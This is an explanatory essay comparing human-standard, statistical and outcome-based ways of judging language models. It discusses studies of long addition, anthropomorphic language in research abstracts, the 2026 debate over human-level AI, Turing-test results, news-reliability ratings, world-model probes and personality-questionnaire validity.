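# Comparing AI reasoning with human reasoning: when human standards mislead and when statistical methods are the better comparison

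## Three ways to judge what a language model can do

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Such programs now answer questions, write software and solve mathematics problems. People mostly judge them by comparison with humans, setting them a bar exam, a psychology experiment or an olympiad paper and describing the result in words such as "understands" or "reasons". That comparison is sometimes informative and sometimes misleading. Researchers can instead compare the program with a statistical method whose behaviour they already know, or ignore how it works and check whether its answers are right.

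### How developers make a language model

A model handles text as tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which does little except continue text. It may well continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

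Further training makes the model useful. Developers first train it on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good replies, so that it learns to follow instructions. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm changes its weights to make good answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, good answers are the ones people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers, which works for mathematics problems with a known solution or code that has to pass tests. Many recent models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. This training doesn't look much like schooling, although the text and the preferences come from people.

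A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still pick up a task from the prompt, the text a user gives it. Given "cold, hot; tall, short; early," a model will continue with "late", though nobody has told it to give opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning. It matters for fair comparison because volunteers in psychology experiments usually get instructions and practice rounds, and a few examples in the prompt are the nearest equivalent for a model.

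### One task, judged three ways

Adding two whole numbers is a convenient test case because everybody agrees on the right answer and knows how a person would get it. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them current in 2025. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers and told the models to write only the sum. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that can run code. Most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

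Human comparison means judging a model by how people perform, learn or explain themselves on the same task. Here the evaluator would ask whether the model adds as well as a person, and would expect it to gain skills in the same order as people do. People who win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can add. In 2025 specialised systems from Google and OpenAI solved olympiad problems at gold-medal level, so on the human pattern the same companies' ordinary models should add without trouble, but they do not. The comparison also depends on which human the evaluator has in mind, because few people could write down the sum of two 75-digit numbers with no intermediate steps, which is roughly what the prompt demanded. Bie and colleagues tried other prompts and found none that helped much, so the ban on intermediate steps may not explain the errors, but a fair comparison would apply it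 to the person too.

Statistical comparison sets the model beside a known prediction method, or explains its errors by probabilities, chiefly those of the text it learned from. For addition, an evaluator would look for a simple random process that makes the same mistakes. Bie and colleagues found one for what they call close carries. In long addition, a column that sums to 10 or more passes a one to the next column. The delicate columns are those that sum to exactly 9 or exactly 10, where an error of one decides whether there is a carry. About a fifth of all columns are like that. Suppose a model gets each of these wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and gets everything else right. On a problem with n close carries, its chance of a correct answer is then

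(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 2%, a model would get a sum with 15 close carries (typically 75 digits long) right about 74% of the time. To test the idea, the researchers took only problems with exactly 15 close carries and chose p for each model to match its error rate on them. Then they counted how many close carries the model got through before its first mistake. The coin-flipping process also predicts those counts, and its predictions were often close, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which matched best. However, several models made mistakes less often than predicted at the last close carry.

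A plausible reason for trouble at these columns is that a language model writes the leftmost digit first, while people add from right to left and so know about each carry before they need it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that the models it studied use a rule of thumb that looks only one column ahead. The rule works for 147 + 291, where the tens make 13, so the hundreds digit needs an extra one and the answer starts with 4. It fails for 147 + 255, where the tens make 9, which suggests no carry, but the units make 12 and bring the tens to 10.

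Other mistakes come from how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves one or two digits at the end unless the length is divisible by three. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the length was divisible by three. With other lengths, it more often misaligned the digits of the two numbers. Someone thinking only of human pupils would have no reason to look for this pattern.

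Close carries and misalignments together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Both categories come from the school method of long addition, so knowing how people add helped identify where to look for errors, and statistics then described the errors found there.

In an outcome check, the evaluator looks only at whether the result is right. For addition, that means matching digits. Bie and colleagues did this leniently, counting a reply as correct even if it gave the right sum and then changed to a wrong one. By this standard, the code-running version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best adder of the seven. It usually wrote a short script for the sum, and it went wrong when it skipped the script or miscopied the result. Someone who needs correct totals has little reason to check anything else, but the outcome is little help in predicting how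 the model will do on a task for which no script exists.

### Competence, performance and a horse

The addition results raise an old question in linguistics and psychology about how performance, which is what a system does on a given test, relates to competence, which is what it can do under ideal conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 for speakers of a language, whose slips of the tongue do not show that they lack the grammar. A system can also do well on a test without having the competence the test is meant to measure.

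The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in 1904 for tapping out the answers to arithmetic questions with a hoof. An official commission found no trickery, and many scientists accepted that the horse could think. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed if the questioner did not know the answer. The horse was reading small changes in people's faces and posture as the taps reached the right number, and Pfungst gave these cues even when he tried not to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, recommends Pfungst's example to AI researchers because he looked for other ways the horse could have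 got the answers.

Mitchell also complains that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability its designers had in mind. Tapping out answers in front of a questioner who knows them has very little construct validity as a test of arithmetic. An exam written for people may not measure the same ability in machines, which can memorise on a scale the exam's designers never had to consider.

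The anxious student is the reverse of Clever Hans, someone who knows the material but fails the exam through nerves. Staying calm in an exam is an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires other than the ability being tested. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a hidden toy, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers objected that searching also takes memory and coordinated reaching, and that young babies may lack those skills rather than the knowledge that the toy exists.

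The same doubt applies to the models that do addition. A bookkeeper who understands carrying but gets one carry in fifty wrong would also produce the (1 − p)ⁿ curve, so the curve cannot show whether the models lack competence. A rule that looks only one column ahead is different, because it gives some wrong answers even when applied carefully. Bie and colleagues take the harsher view that the models have not found a reliable way to add.

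### Bias in both directions

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers apply the distinction unevenly. They ask whether a model that succeeds is another Clever Hans, but seldom ask whether one that fails is another anxious student. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers reasonably want to avoid anthropomorphic bias, which is attributing human qualities to a system without sufficient evidence. Overcorrecting leads to anthropocentric bias, which is denying that a system has an ability because it fails or succeeds differently from a human.

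Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability. A model can have the ability and still fail because the test makes auxiliary demands, such as counting in a test of analogy. It can also fail because its computation is limited. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that repeats an internal step as many times as the experimenter allows. One test item described someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps but "glow sticks", the right answer, after more steps with the same weights and question. One part of a network can also interfere with another. Small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, can already contain a general method while memorised answers still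 cause errors on new problems.

A model's defenders can always offer an excuse of this kind, so it needs limits. Millière and Rathkopf require that an auxiliary demand actually lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability under test. People will disagree about independence in some cases, but the condition does exclude some excuses. Carrying, for example, could hardly count as an auxiliary demand in a test of addition, because it is part of adding.

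They call the misreading of success mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that when a model matches or beats people by a substantially different method, that method cannot be general. In their example, addition, a giant table of memorised sums would not count as competence because it could not solve a new sum, but a general procedure would count, however odd it looked. Real models do use odd procedures. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined the internals of three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a rising spiral. The models add by combining the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, a little like turning a clock hand.

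The helix is a reason to treat whether a model's method is general and whether it is human-like as separate questions. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), another study of a model's internals, links the two by starting from the premise that a model able to add arbitrary numbers is probably running something akin to the human algorithm. The 2025 models' performance on long numbers is reason enough to doubt that they are competent at addition, and that doubt doesn't require chauvinism.

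A critic can answer that human abilities are the only available standard, because humans are the only undisputed case of thinking that works through language and models learn from text that humans wrote. Millière and Rathkopf concede that the inquiry presumably has to start from human abilities, but they object to treating features of the human case as requirements. They treat human abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", or templates for a search. For example, a researcher starts with how people draw analogies, looks for something similar in the model, and revises the description of the ability as evidence comes in. They also point out that if the definition of an ability includes the biological material that carries it out, no silicon machine can have that ability, whatever experiments show.

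That answers anyone who excludes models by definition, but it gives less guidance on how far a description may be revised. If we revise the description of "analogical reasoning" until it fits whatever a model does, then crediting the model with it no longer helps much in predicting how the model will handle the next analogy. Millière and Rathkopf expect such revisions and even welcome them, since they may lead to a new vocabulary for machine abilities, but they want each revision to predict and explain more than the last. The coin-flipping account of carries already does rather well by that standard, and it draws little on psychology.

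### Human words in research abstracts

Some evidence on how strong the human habit is comes from the wording of research papers. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (LLM stands for large language model), measured it with a tool from Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*. The tool takes a sentence that mentions a piece of technology, blanks out the mention, and uses a small language model to estimate which word belongs in the gap. The score compares human with non-human pronouns:

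A = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. A sentence saying that a system "must decide" whether to admit a job scores high, while one saying that an approach "delivers forecast improvements" scores low.

Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above 0. In the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, the share of such abstracts rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022. The share also rose among nearly 159,000 computer science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv from January 2023 to December 2024, and it was higher in papers about language models. The paper's text and chart give quite different figures for the arXiv share, so only the rise is safe to quote.

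AnthroScore has its own construct validity problem. Cheng and colleagues labelled 400 sentences by hand, and the ones they judged anthropomorphic tended to score higher, but one of their high-scoring examples denies that language models think. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, had annotators grade every sentence in the abstracts of one large 2022 conference. The correlation between AnthroScore and the human grades was only about 0.19. The grades track how anthropomorphic a whole abstract is, which is not quite what AnthroScore measures, but 0.19 is still low. Using their own classifier, Shardlow and colleagues also found that anthropomorphic language increased over time at every venue they examined, so the trend looks real even if the percentages mean less than they seem to.

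Ibrahim and Cheng are interested in wording mainly as a symptom of five assumptions: that human-like methods are the best way to train models, that a safe model must reason about human values, that tests should measure models in human-like ways, that human-like behaviour warrants attributing human-like blame or intentions, and that using a model resembles talking to a person. To counter the first, they cite models that read raw bytes instead of word-like tokens, which makes them less sensitive to spelling errors. They would keep the human analogy, which they credit with instruction training and chain-of-thought prompting, but they ask for "a both-and, rather than an either-or approach", with more effort on the neglected alternatives. For testing, that includes starting from the task models are trained to do, which is predicting text, and looking for errors where that task would produce them.

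## The 2026 dispute over whether AI already has human-level intelligence

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Judging language models by human standards, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current models have general intelligence, the broad ability that people show across many kinds of problem. Their critics reply that a model only continues text according to probabilities, so its resemblance to people is superficial.

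### The argument from behaviour

The essay starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. People clearly meet this definition and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, however well it calculates, but Chen and colleagues accept that any exact line between the two would be arbitrary. In long extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we infer other people's intelligence from how they talk, act and solve problems, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand, and that no single test settles it. They hold that fairness requires treating machines the same way.

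They then strike out requirements that people do not meet either. Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the essay, lists four of these. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a human brain works, or surpass people. What remains is breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for it into three tiers:

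- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third because few people reach it. They conclude that models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

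The essay also answers ten objections. One is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine pieces of their training text and so must fail on anything really new. Chen and colleagues answer that models have solved new, unpublished mathematics problems, according to Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026). Another objection is that models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they would change. The essay replies that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, which a system can show by answering "what if" questions.

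Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They argue that it does not require independence either, because the Oracle at Delphi, imagined as always right, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Models need far more text than a child does, but they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one. They also compare models that state falsehoods with confidence to people with false memories.

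The reply about bodies is hard to reconcile with the definition. Daniel Story pointed out in the comments on Daily Nous that if general intelligence means doing what humans can do, counting tasks that involve movement isn't obviously biased. The word "almost" allows some exceptions, but Chen and colleagues do not say how many. Their reply about world models is weaker because it replaces a claim about what is inside a system with a claim about its answers. Someone who doubts that a system's right answers come from a world model is unlikely to accept more right answers as proof.

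### What the judges noticed in the Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then says which is the person. Chen and colleagues cite the result from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Interrogators who were only guessing would have picked the machine as the person half the time.

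In the 2025 Turing test, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 56%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, in 23%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators talked to one partner at a time, and judged GPT-4 human in 54% of conversations and real people in 67%. The 2025 version is harder because the machine has to seem more human than the person it is compared with.

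The 73% depended on a prompt that told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly writes fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. When the prompt simply told it to seem human, its rate fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen think it matters little whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt get the credit, since a developer could train the same manner into the model. They also argue that tricks of style cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to beat a real person in each game.

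The judges, though, mostly paid attention to small talk and style rather than intelligence. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned style, such as a typo. Judges tended to be more accurate when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity, so a model that knows a great deal has to hide that knowledge to seem human. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness and only indirectly of intelligence.

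Even how humanlike a model seems depends on who or what is judging. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared social media posts by nine open-weight models with posts by people, and found that statistical classifiers could still tell them apart. This does not contradict Jones and Bergen, because the models and the kind of text were different, but it does suggest that human judges in a short chat can miss regularities that a classifier detects. The Turing test therefore adds little to the case for general intelligence, which depends mostly on the expert tier.

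### Seven differences between people and models

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) made the opposing case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, two months before the *Nature* essay. They divide human judgment into seven stages and find that people and language models diverge at each one.

| Difference | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
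|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception, the body and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a whole situation | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what might have happened | Rely on surface correlations |
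| Metacognition | Notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Commit themselves, with something at stake | Predict the next token, with nothing at stake |

They call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording replaces checking whether something is true. A reader receives a finished answer and feels informed without having weighed any evidence. They argue that this happens even when the answer is correct, so better accuracy would not prevent it.

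Some of these differences are hard to dispute. A language model had no childhood, and it does not lose its job over a bad answer. Others are claims about what happens inside a model, and a few of these seem too strong. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked eight models to rate news outlets and found that the larger ones more often declined for lack of information. This is evidence against the idea that a model must always answer, but it does not show that a model monitors its own uncertainty, since developers can train it to decline.

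The comparison is also uneven in places. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model reading a transcript may take a threat, such as "say that again and see what happens", for a neutral remark, while a person would hear the tone and see the speaker's face. The fair comparison is with a person who has only the transcript, and most human readers would recognise the threat from the words.

### Fifty people, six models and the news

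The main experiment behind the opposing case comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi. They tested six models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each model received the text of a news site's homepage, with no definition of reliability, and had to call the site reliable or unreliable, state its political leaning and give keywords to explain the choice. From 7,715 English-language sites, Loru and colleagues kept the 2,286 that were active and that all six models classified in usable form. They compared the models' labels with those of NewsGuard, whose experts rate news sites on matters such as corrections and transparency about ownership.

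The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of them, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. All six models rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist rhetoric often appears alongside misinformation in the training text, and that the models therefore misjudge legitimate right-leaning newspapers whose wording overlaps with that of conspiracy sites.

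Next, the researchers gave the models only web addresses, without the homepages. They scored the ratings with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

The people and the models followed the same procedure. They chose criteria from a fixed list, consulted the site's content and justified a rating, but they prioritized different criteria. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi reports that 50 people took part. He writes that they appealed to outside facts, earlier events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. He concludes that models cannot check a claim against knowledge of the world or a source's record, as people do.

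The errors on right-leaning sites are good evidence that the models used a shortcut. A simple statistical method that counts suspicious words would be expected to make these errors, but someone who assumed the models were weighing editorial standards would not have predicted them. One could test this directly by training such a word counter on the same homepages and seeing whether it rejects the same newspapers.

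The web-address result is harder to interpret. A model given only the address must be using the name itself or something it learned about the outlet in training, which for a well-known newspaper amounts to its reputation. People do this too, and Quattrociocchi lists the outlet's record among the things they consider. The justifications are weaker evidence, because the reasons a person or a model gives may not be what produced the rating. The paper accordingly makes a weaker claim than the magazine article, saying only that models "may rely on" word associations. All six models were also several generations old by late 2026, and two of them, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were cheap versions even when new.

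### What "it is only statistics" leaves out

The news experiment concerns one task, but the general argument is that no result could show understanding in a system that works by probabilities. It has several versions. *Against LLM Reductionism* lists some of them, including that models merely match patterns, rephrase the web or look answers up in an enormous table. Quattrociocchi and colleagues put it mathematically. Suppose a model has so far seen the tokens w₁ to wₜ, which together form the context cₜ. It gives every token w in its vocabulary a probability

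P(w | cₜ)

and draws the next token from those probabilities. They picture this as a random walk on a graph. The points of the graph are tokens, the links between them carry the probabilities, and an answer is the path that the model happens to take. They say that nothing in the graph marks a true path off from a false one, so what looks like a conclusion is only the place where the walk stops.

The probabilities in this picture depend on all the preceding text, so a graph with one point per token can't have fixed probabilities on its links. After "The capital of France is" the likely next word is "Paris", and after "The capital of Peru is" it is "Lima", although both phrases end in the same word. To fix the probabilities, each point has to stand for a whole context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, contexts of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of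 atoms in the observable universe. No computer can store such a graph, so the model has to calculate the links from each point when it reaches that point. The description doesn't explain how it does this.

Almost anything that writes its output one piece at a time can be described as walking on a graph. For example, a correct addition program that prints its answer digit by digit gives the right digit probability 1 and every other digit probability 0, and always reaches the right sum. So a system can walk on a graph and still compute a correct answer by a general method. Whether language models do this is a separate question, and the models that added long numbers in 2025 often did not.

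The argument worked much better against earlier technology. An n-gram model estimates the next word by counting which words followed the last few words in its training text. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* notes that the claim about mere transitions between symbols plausibly described such systems, and that it can hold for a newer model only if the model has no meaningful internal states. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that drawing a token does not favour truth, but training with rewards for correct answers changes the probabilities from which the token is drawn.

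Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects instead that Chen and colleagues compare people and models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from the human case. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He thinks this principle is enough to explain the models' behaviour without any appeal to understanding. He would accept general intelligence in a machine only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

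Engineers know the training procedure and the architecture in more detail than they know what the training produced. Bergen, a linguist who co-wrote the essay, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes this opacity to the models' new architecture, their enormous number of weights and the quantity of training data. Similarly, knowing that natural selection shaped the brain by favouring reproduction tells us very little about how anyone does long division.

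Vannacci's condition is also too strict. A working computer's mechanism always accounts for what it does, so no computer program could meet the condition, although he says he does not rule out machine intelligence in principle. If neuroscientists completely explained the brain, the same reasoning would seem to make human intelligence unnecessary as an explanation too. He can reply that people are intelligent by definition, since the concept comes from them. That reply is fair, but it does not show what a model's mechanism can do.

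### Looking for a world model inside the network

Researchers can examine that mechanism directly, often with a probe, a small classifier used to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activity and check whether the output changes to match.

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network only to predict the next move from written lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Their probes read the contents of the squares from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers changed this activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions shifted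 to moves that were legal in that position. The network had evidently learned something about the board and was using it to predict moves.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) found something similar in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*. They trained a network on short programs in which, for example, a is 5, b equals a, and the network must give the value of b. Some chains were four steps long, with irrelevant assignments in between. The network guessed at first, then adopted a shallow rule that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chain systematically. By altering its internal activity, the researchers showed that it stored values and passed them along as it worked. Describing its method as "a shallow statistical shortcut" would have been accurate at the middle stage but not by the end of training.

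There is also evidence on the other side. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the answers, it contained streets that do not and could not exist. The networks also made mistakes when forced to take detours. This bears on Chen and colleagues' claim that a world model only requires the ability to answer "what if" questions, because a system may answer most of them correctly from an incoherent map and still fail when a road is closed.

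These were small networks with one narrow task each, so they do not show what a commercial model represents when it reads a news story. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that general-purpose models represent numbers as a helix, which shows that these models can build structured representations too. Together, the studies refute the claim that a system trained to predict the next token *cannot* represent a situation, but they do not justify assuming that it has done so in a particular case, or done it well.

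A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, prefers studies of this kind to the older debate about whether models only interpolate between their training examples. The commenter notes that in a space with very many dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the region the examples enclose, so "only interpolates" has little clear meaning.

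### What behaviour shows when the system learned from human text

None of this justifies counting good behaviour equally for a person and a model. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave the clearest objection on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could, in principle, hold a suitable reply to every typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Behaviour alone therefore cannot define intelligence. It can still be evidence, but we have to weigh it with everything else we know, including how the system came about. Maudlin compares this with judging fruit in a grocer's shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that the fruit grew on a tree, but not once you learn that someone has been making convincing imitations.

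The point can be put in terms of probability. Let B be some behaviour and A the ability it is supposed to reveal. Seeing B multiplies the odds that the system has A by

P(B | A) / P(B | not A)

Suppose, using invented figures, that people with an ability produce a certain behaviour 90% of the time, and people without it 10% of the time. Seeing the behaviour then multiplies the odds that someone has the ability by nine. If a system without the ability could still produce the behaviour 60% of the time by imitating human text, seeing it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that models' answers systematically resemble human reasoning because the models learned from human explanations. Their training text so often puts "smoke" near "fire" that a model can name fire as the cause of smoke without working it out.

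How much the number rises depends on the behaviour. Small talk in a Turing test is easy to imitate because the internet is full of it. An unpublished mathematics problem is a far better test because there is no solution to copy, and Chen and colleagues have a strong case when they rely on that kind of evidence. A look-up table can't explain such results, since a model has far too few weights to store a reply to every conversation and must use rules that cover many cases. Maudlin answers that the size of the table is irrelevant. He is right when the table is used as an objection to the definition, but not when it is used to explain actual models. It is still unknown how general the models' rules are.

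Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make that point against Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They recall that pigeons in the 1960s learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want evidence that a system stays reliable when conditions change, and say that current models are still brittle and sensitive to wording. They also play down AI's solutions to open mathematics problems by early 2026 as mostly recombining known techniques. AI's mathematical proofs of late 2026 have made that judgement much harder to defend.

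Critics have changed the requirements before. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people treated chess as a mark of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and gave it less weight afterward. Some critics surely acted in bad faith, but part of the change came from learning that a machine can play superb chess and do nothing else. Nobody could have known this from watching human grandmasters, who have many other abilities.

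Success in expert exams is also weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a person. We generalise from a person's success because we have met many people and human abilities tend to occur together. The 2025 models' trouble with long sums shows that a machine's abilities may not, so each ability needs its own evidence. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a set of related abilities that are hard to separate, and answers the question in the essay's title with both yes and no.

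## Exams written for people, a proved theorem and failed office tasks

An examiner can ask a candidate only a few dozen of the thousands of fair questions. The score still helps predict how the candidate would do on the rest, because human abilities tend to occur together. Researchers have begun to check whether the same links between abilities hold in language models, and have found that some do not.

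### Why a few questions are enough for a person

Suppose a pupil believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when they should have 5, 7 and 5. Every haiku the pupil writes will be wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of exams on this observation. People misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways out of the countless possible ones, and a good exam catches each of them.

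In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must therefore have the concept. The same is true of models if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people or, more generally, if the keystone catches every misunderstanding a model can have. If it misses one, the model can pass the exam and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

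Exams also depend on untested links between abilities. The bar exam does not need to test whether candidates would invent court rulings, because hardly anyone who knows enough law to pass would do so. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast the publicity about AI and the bar exam with a case in Wyoming, where a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up. A model's exam score does predict its score on more questions of the same kind, but lawyers' work seldom consists of answering such questions.

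### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests to credit models with human traits, and to develop tests made for AI. They rely on measurement invariance, a requirement from psychological testing that a score mean the same thing in two different populations. A wordy arithmetic problem fails this requirement if poor readers of English are less likely to solve it than good readers with the same arithmetic ability. The problem then makes the poor readers look worse at arithmetic than they are.

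Let X be the answers, ξ the trait that the test is meant to measure, g the group and F the probability distribution of the answers. Measurement invariance then means that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Once we know how much of the trait someone has, learning which group they belong to should not change our prediction of their answers. Nobody can observe ξ directly, so psychologists usually fit a model for each question i:

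Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ is a baseline, εᵢ is noise, and the loading λᵢ measures how strongly the trait is connected to the answer. If the loadings differ clearly between two groups, the test works differently for each.

Sühr and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times, with some randomness in its answers. Respondents rate one item, meant to measure open-mindedness, by how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. With standardised scores, the squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36%. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6%, and the item was almost as strongly connected with neuroticism.

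The result is a good reason not to read GPT-4's questionnaire answers as a personality profile, but it is weaker evidence about what GPT-4 is like. The human figures reflect differences among 470 people, while GPT-4's reflect random variation among 100 runs of one model. A single person who filled in the form 100 times would probably produce strange loadings too. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that experiments in which the model played different personas did not find measurement invariance either.

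Some researchers instead report that a model's average personality scores look human, but a program can easily get such scores without processing the questions. In one reference sample, human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. These questionnaires also contain reversed items, so agreeing that you are talkative raises your extraversion score, while agreeing that you are quiet lowers it. A program that always chose "agree a little" would get 4 on each ordinary item and 2 on each reversed one. With equal numbers of both, it would average 3 on every trait and appear to have an ordinary human personality. Researchers who report a human-like average should first compare it with this program's.

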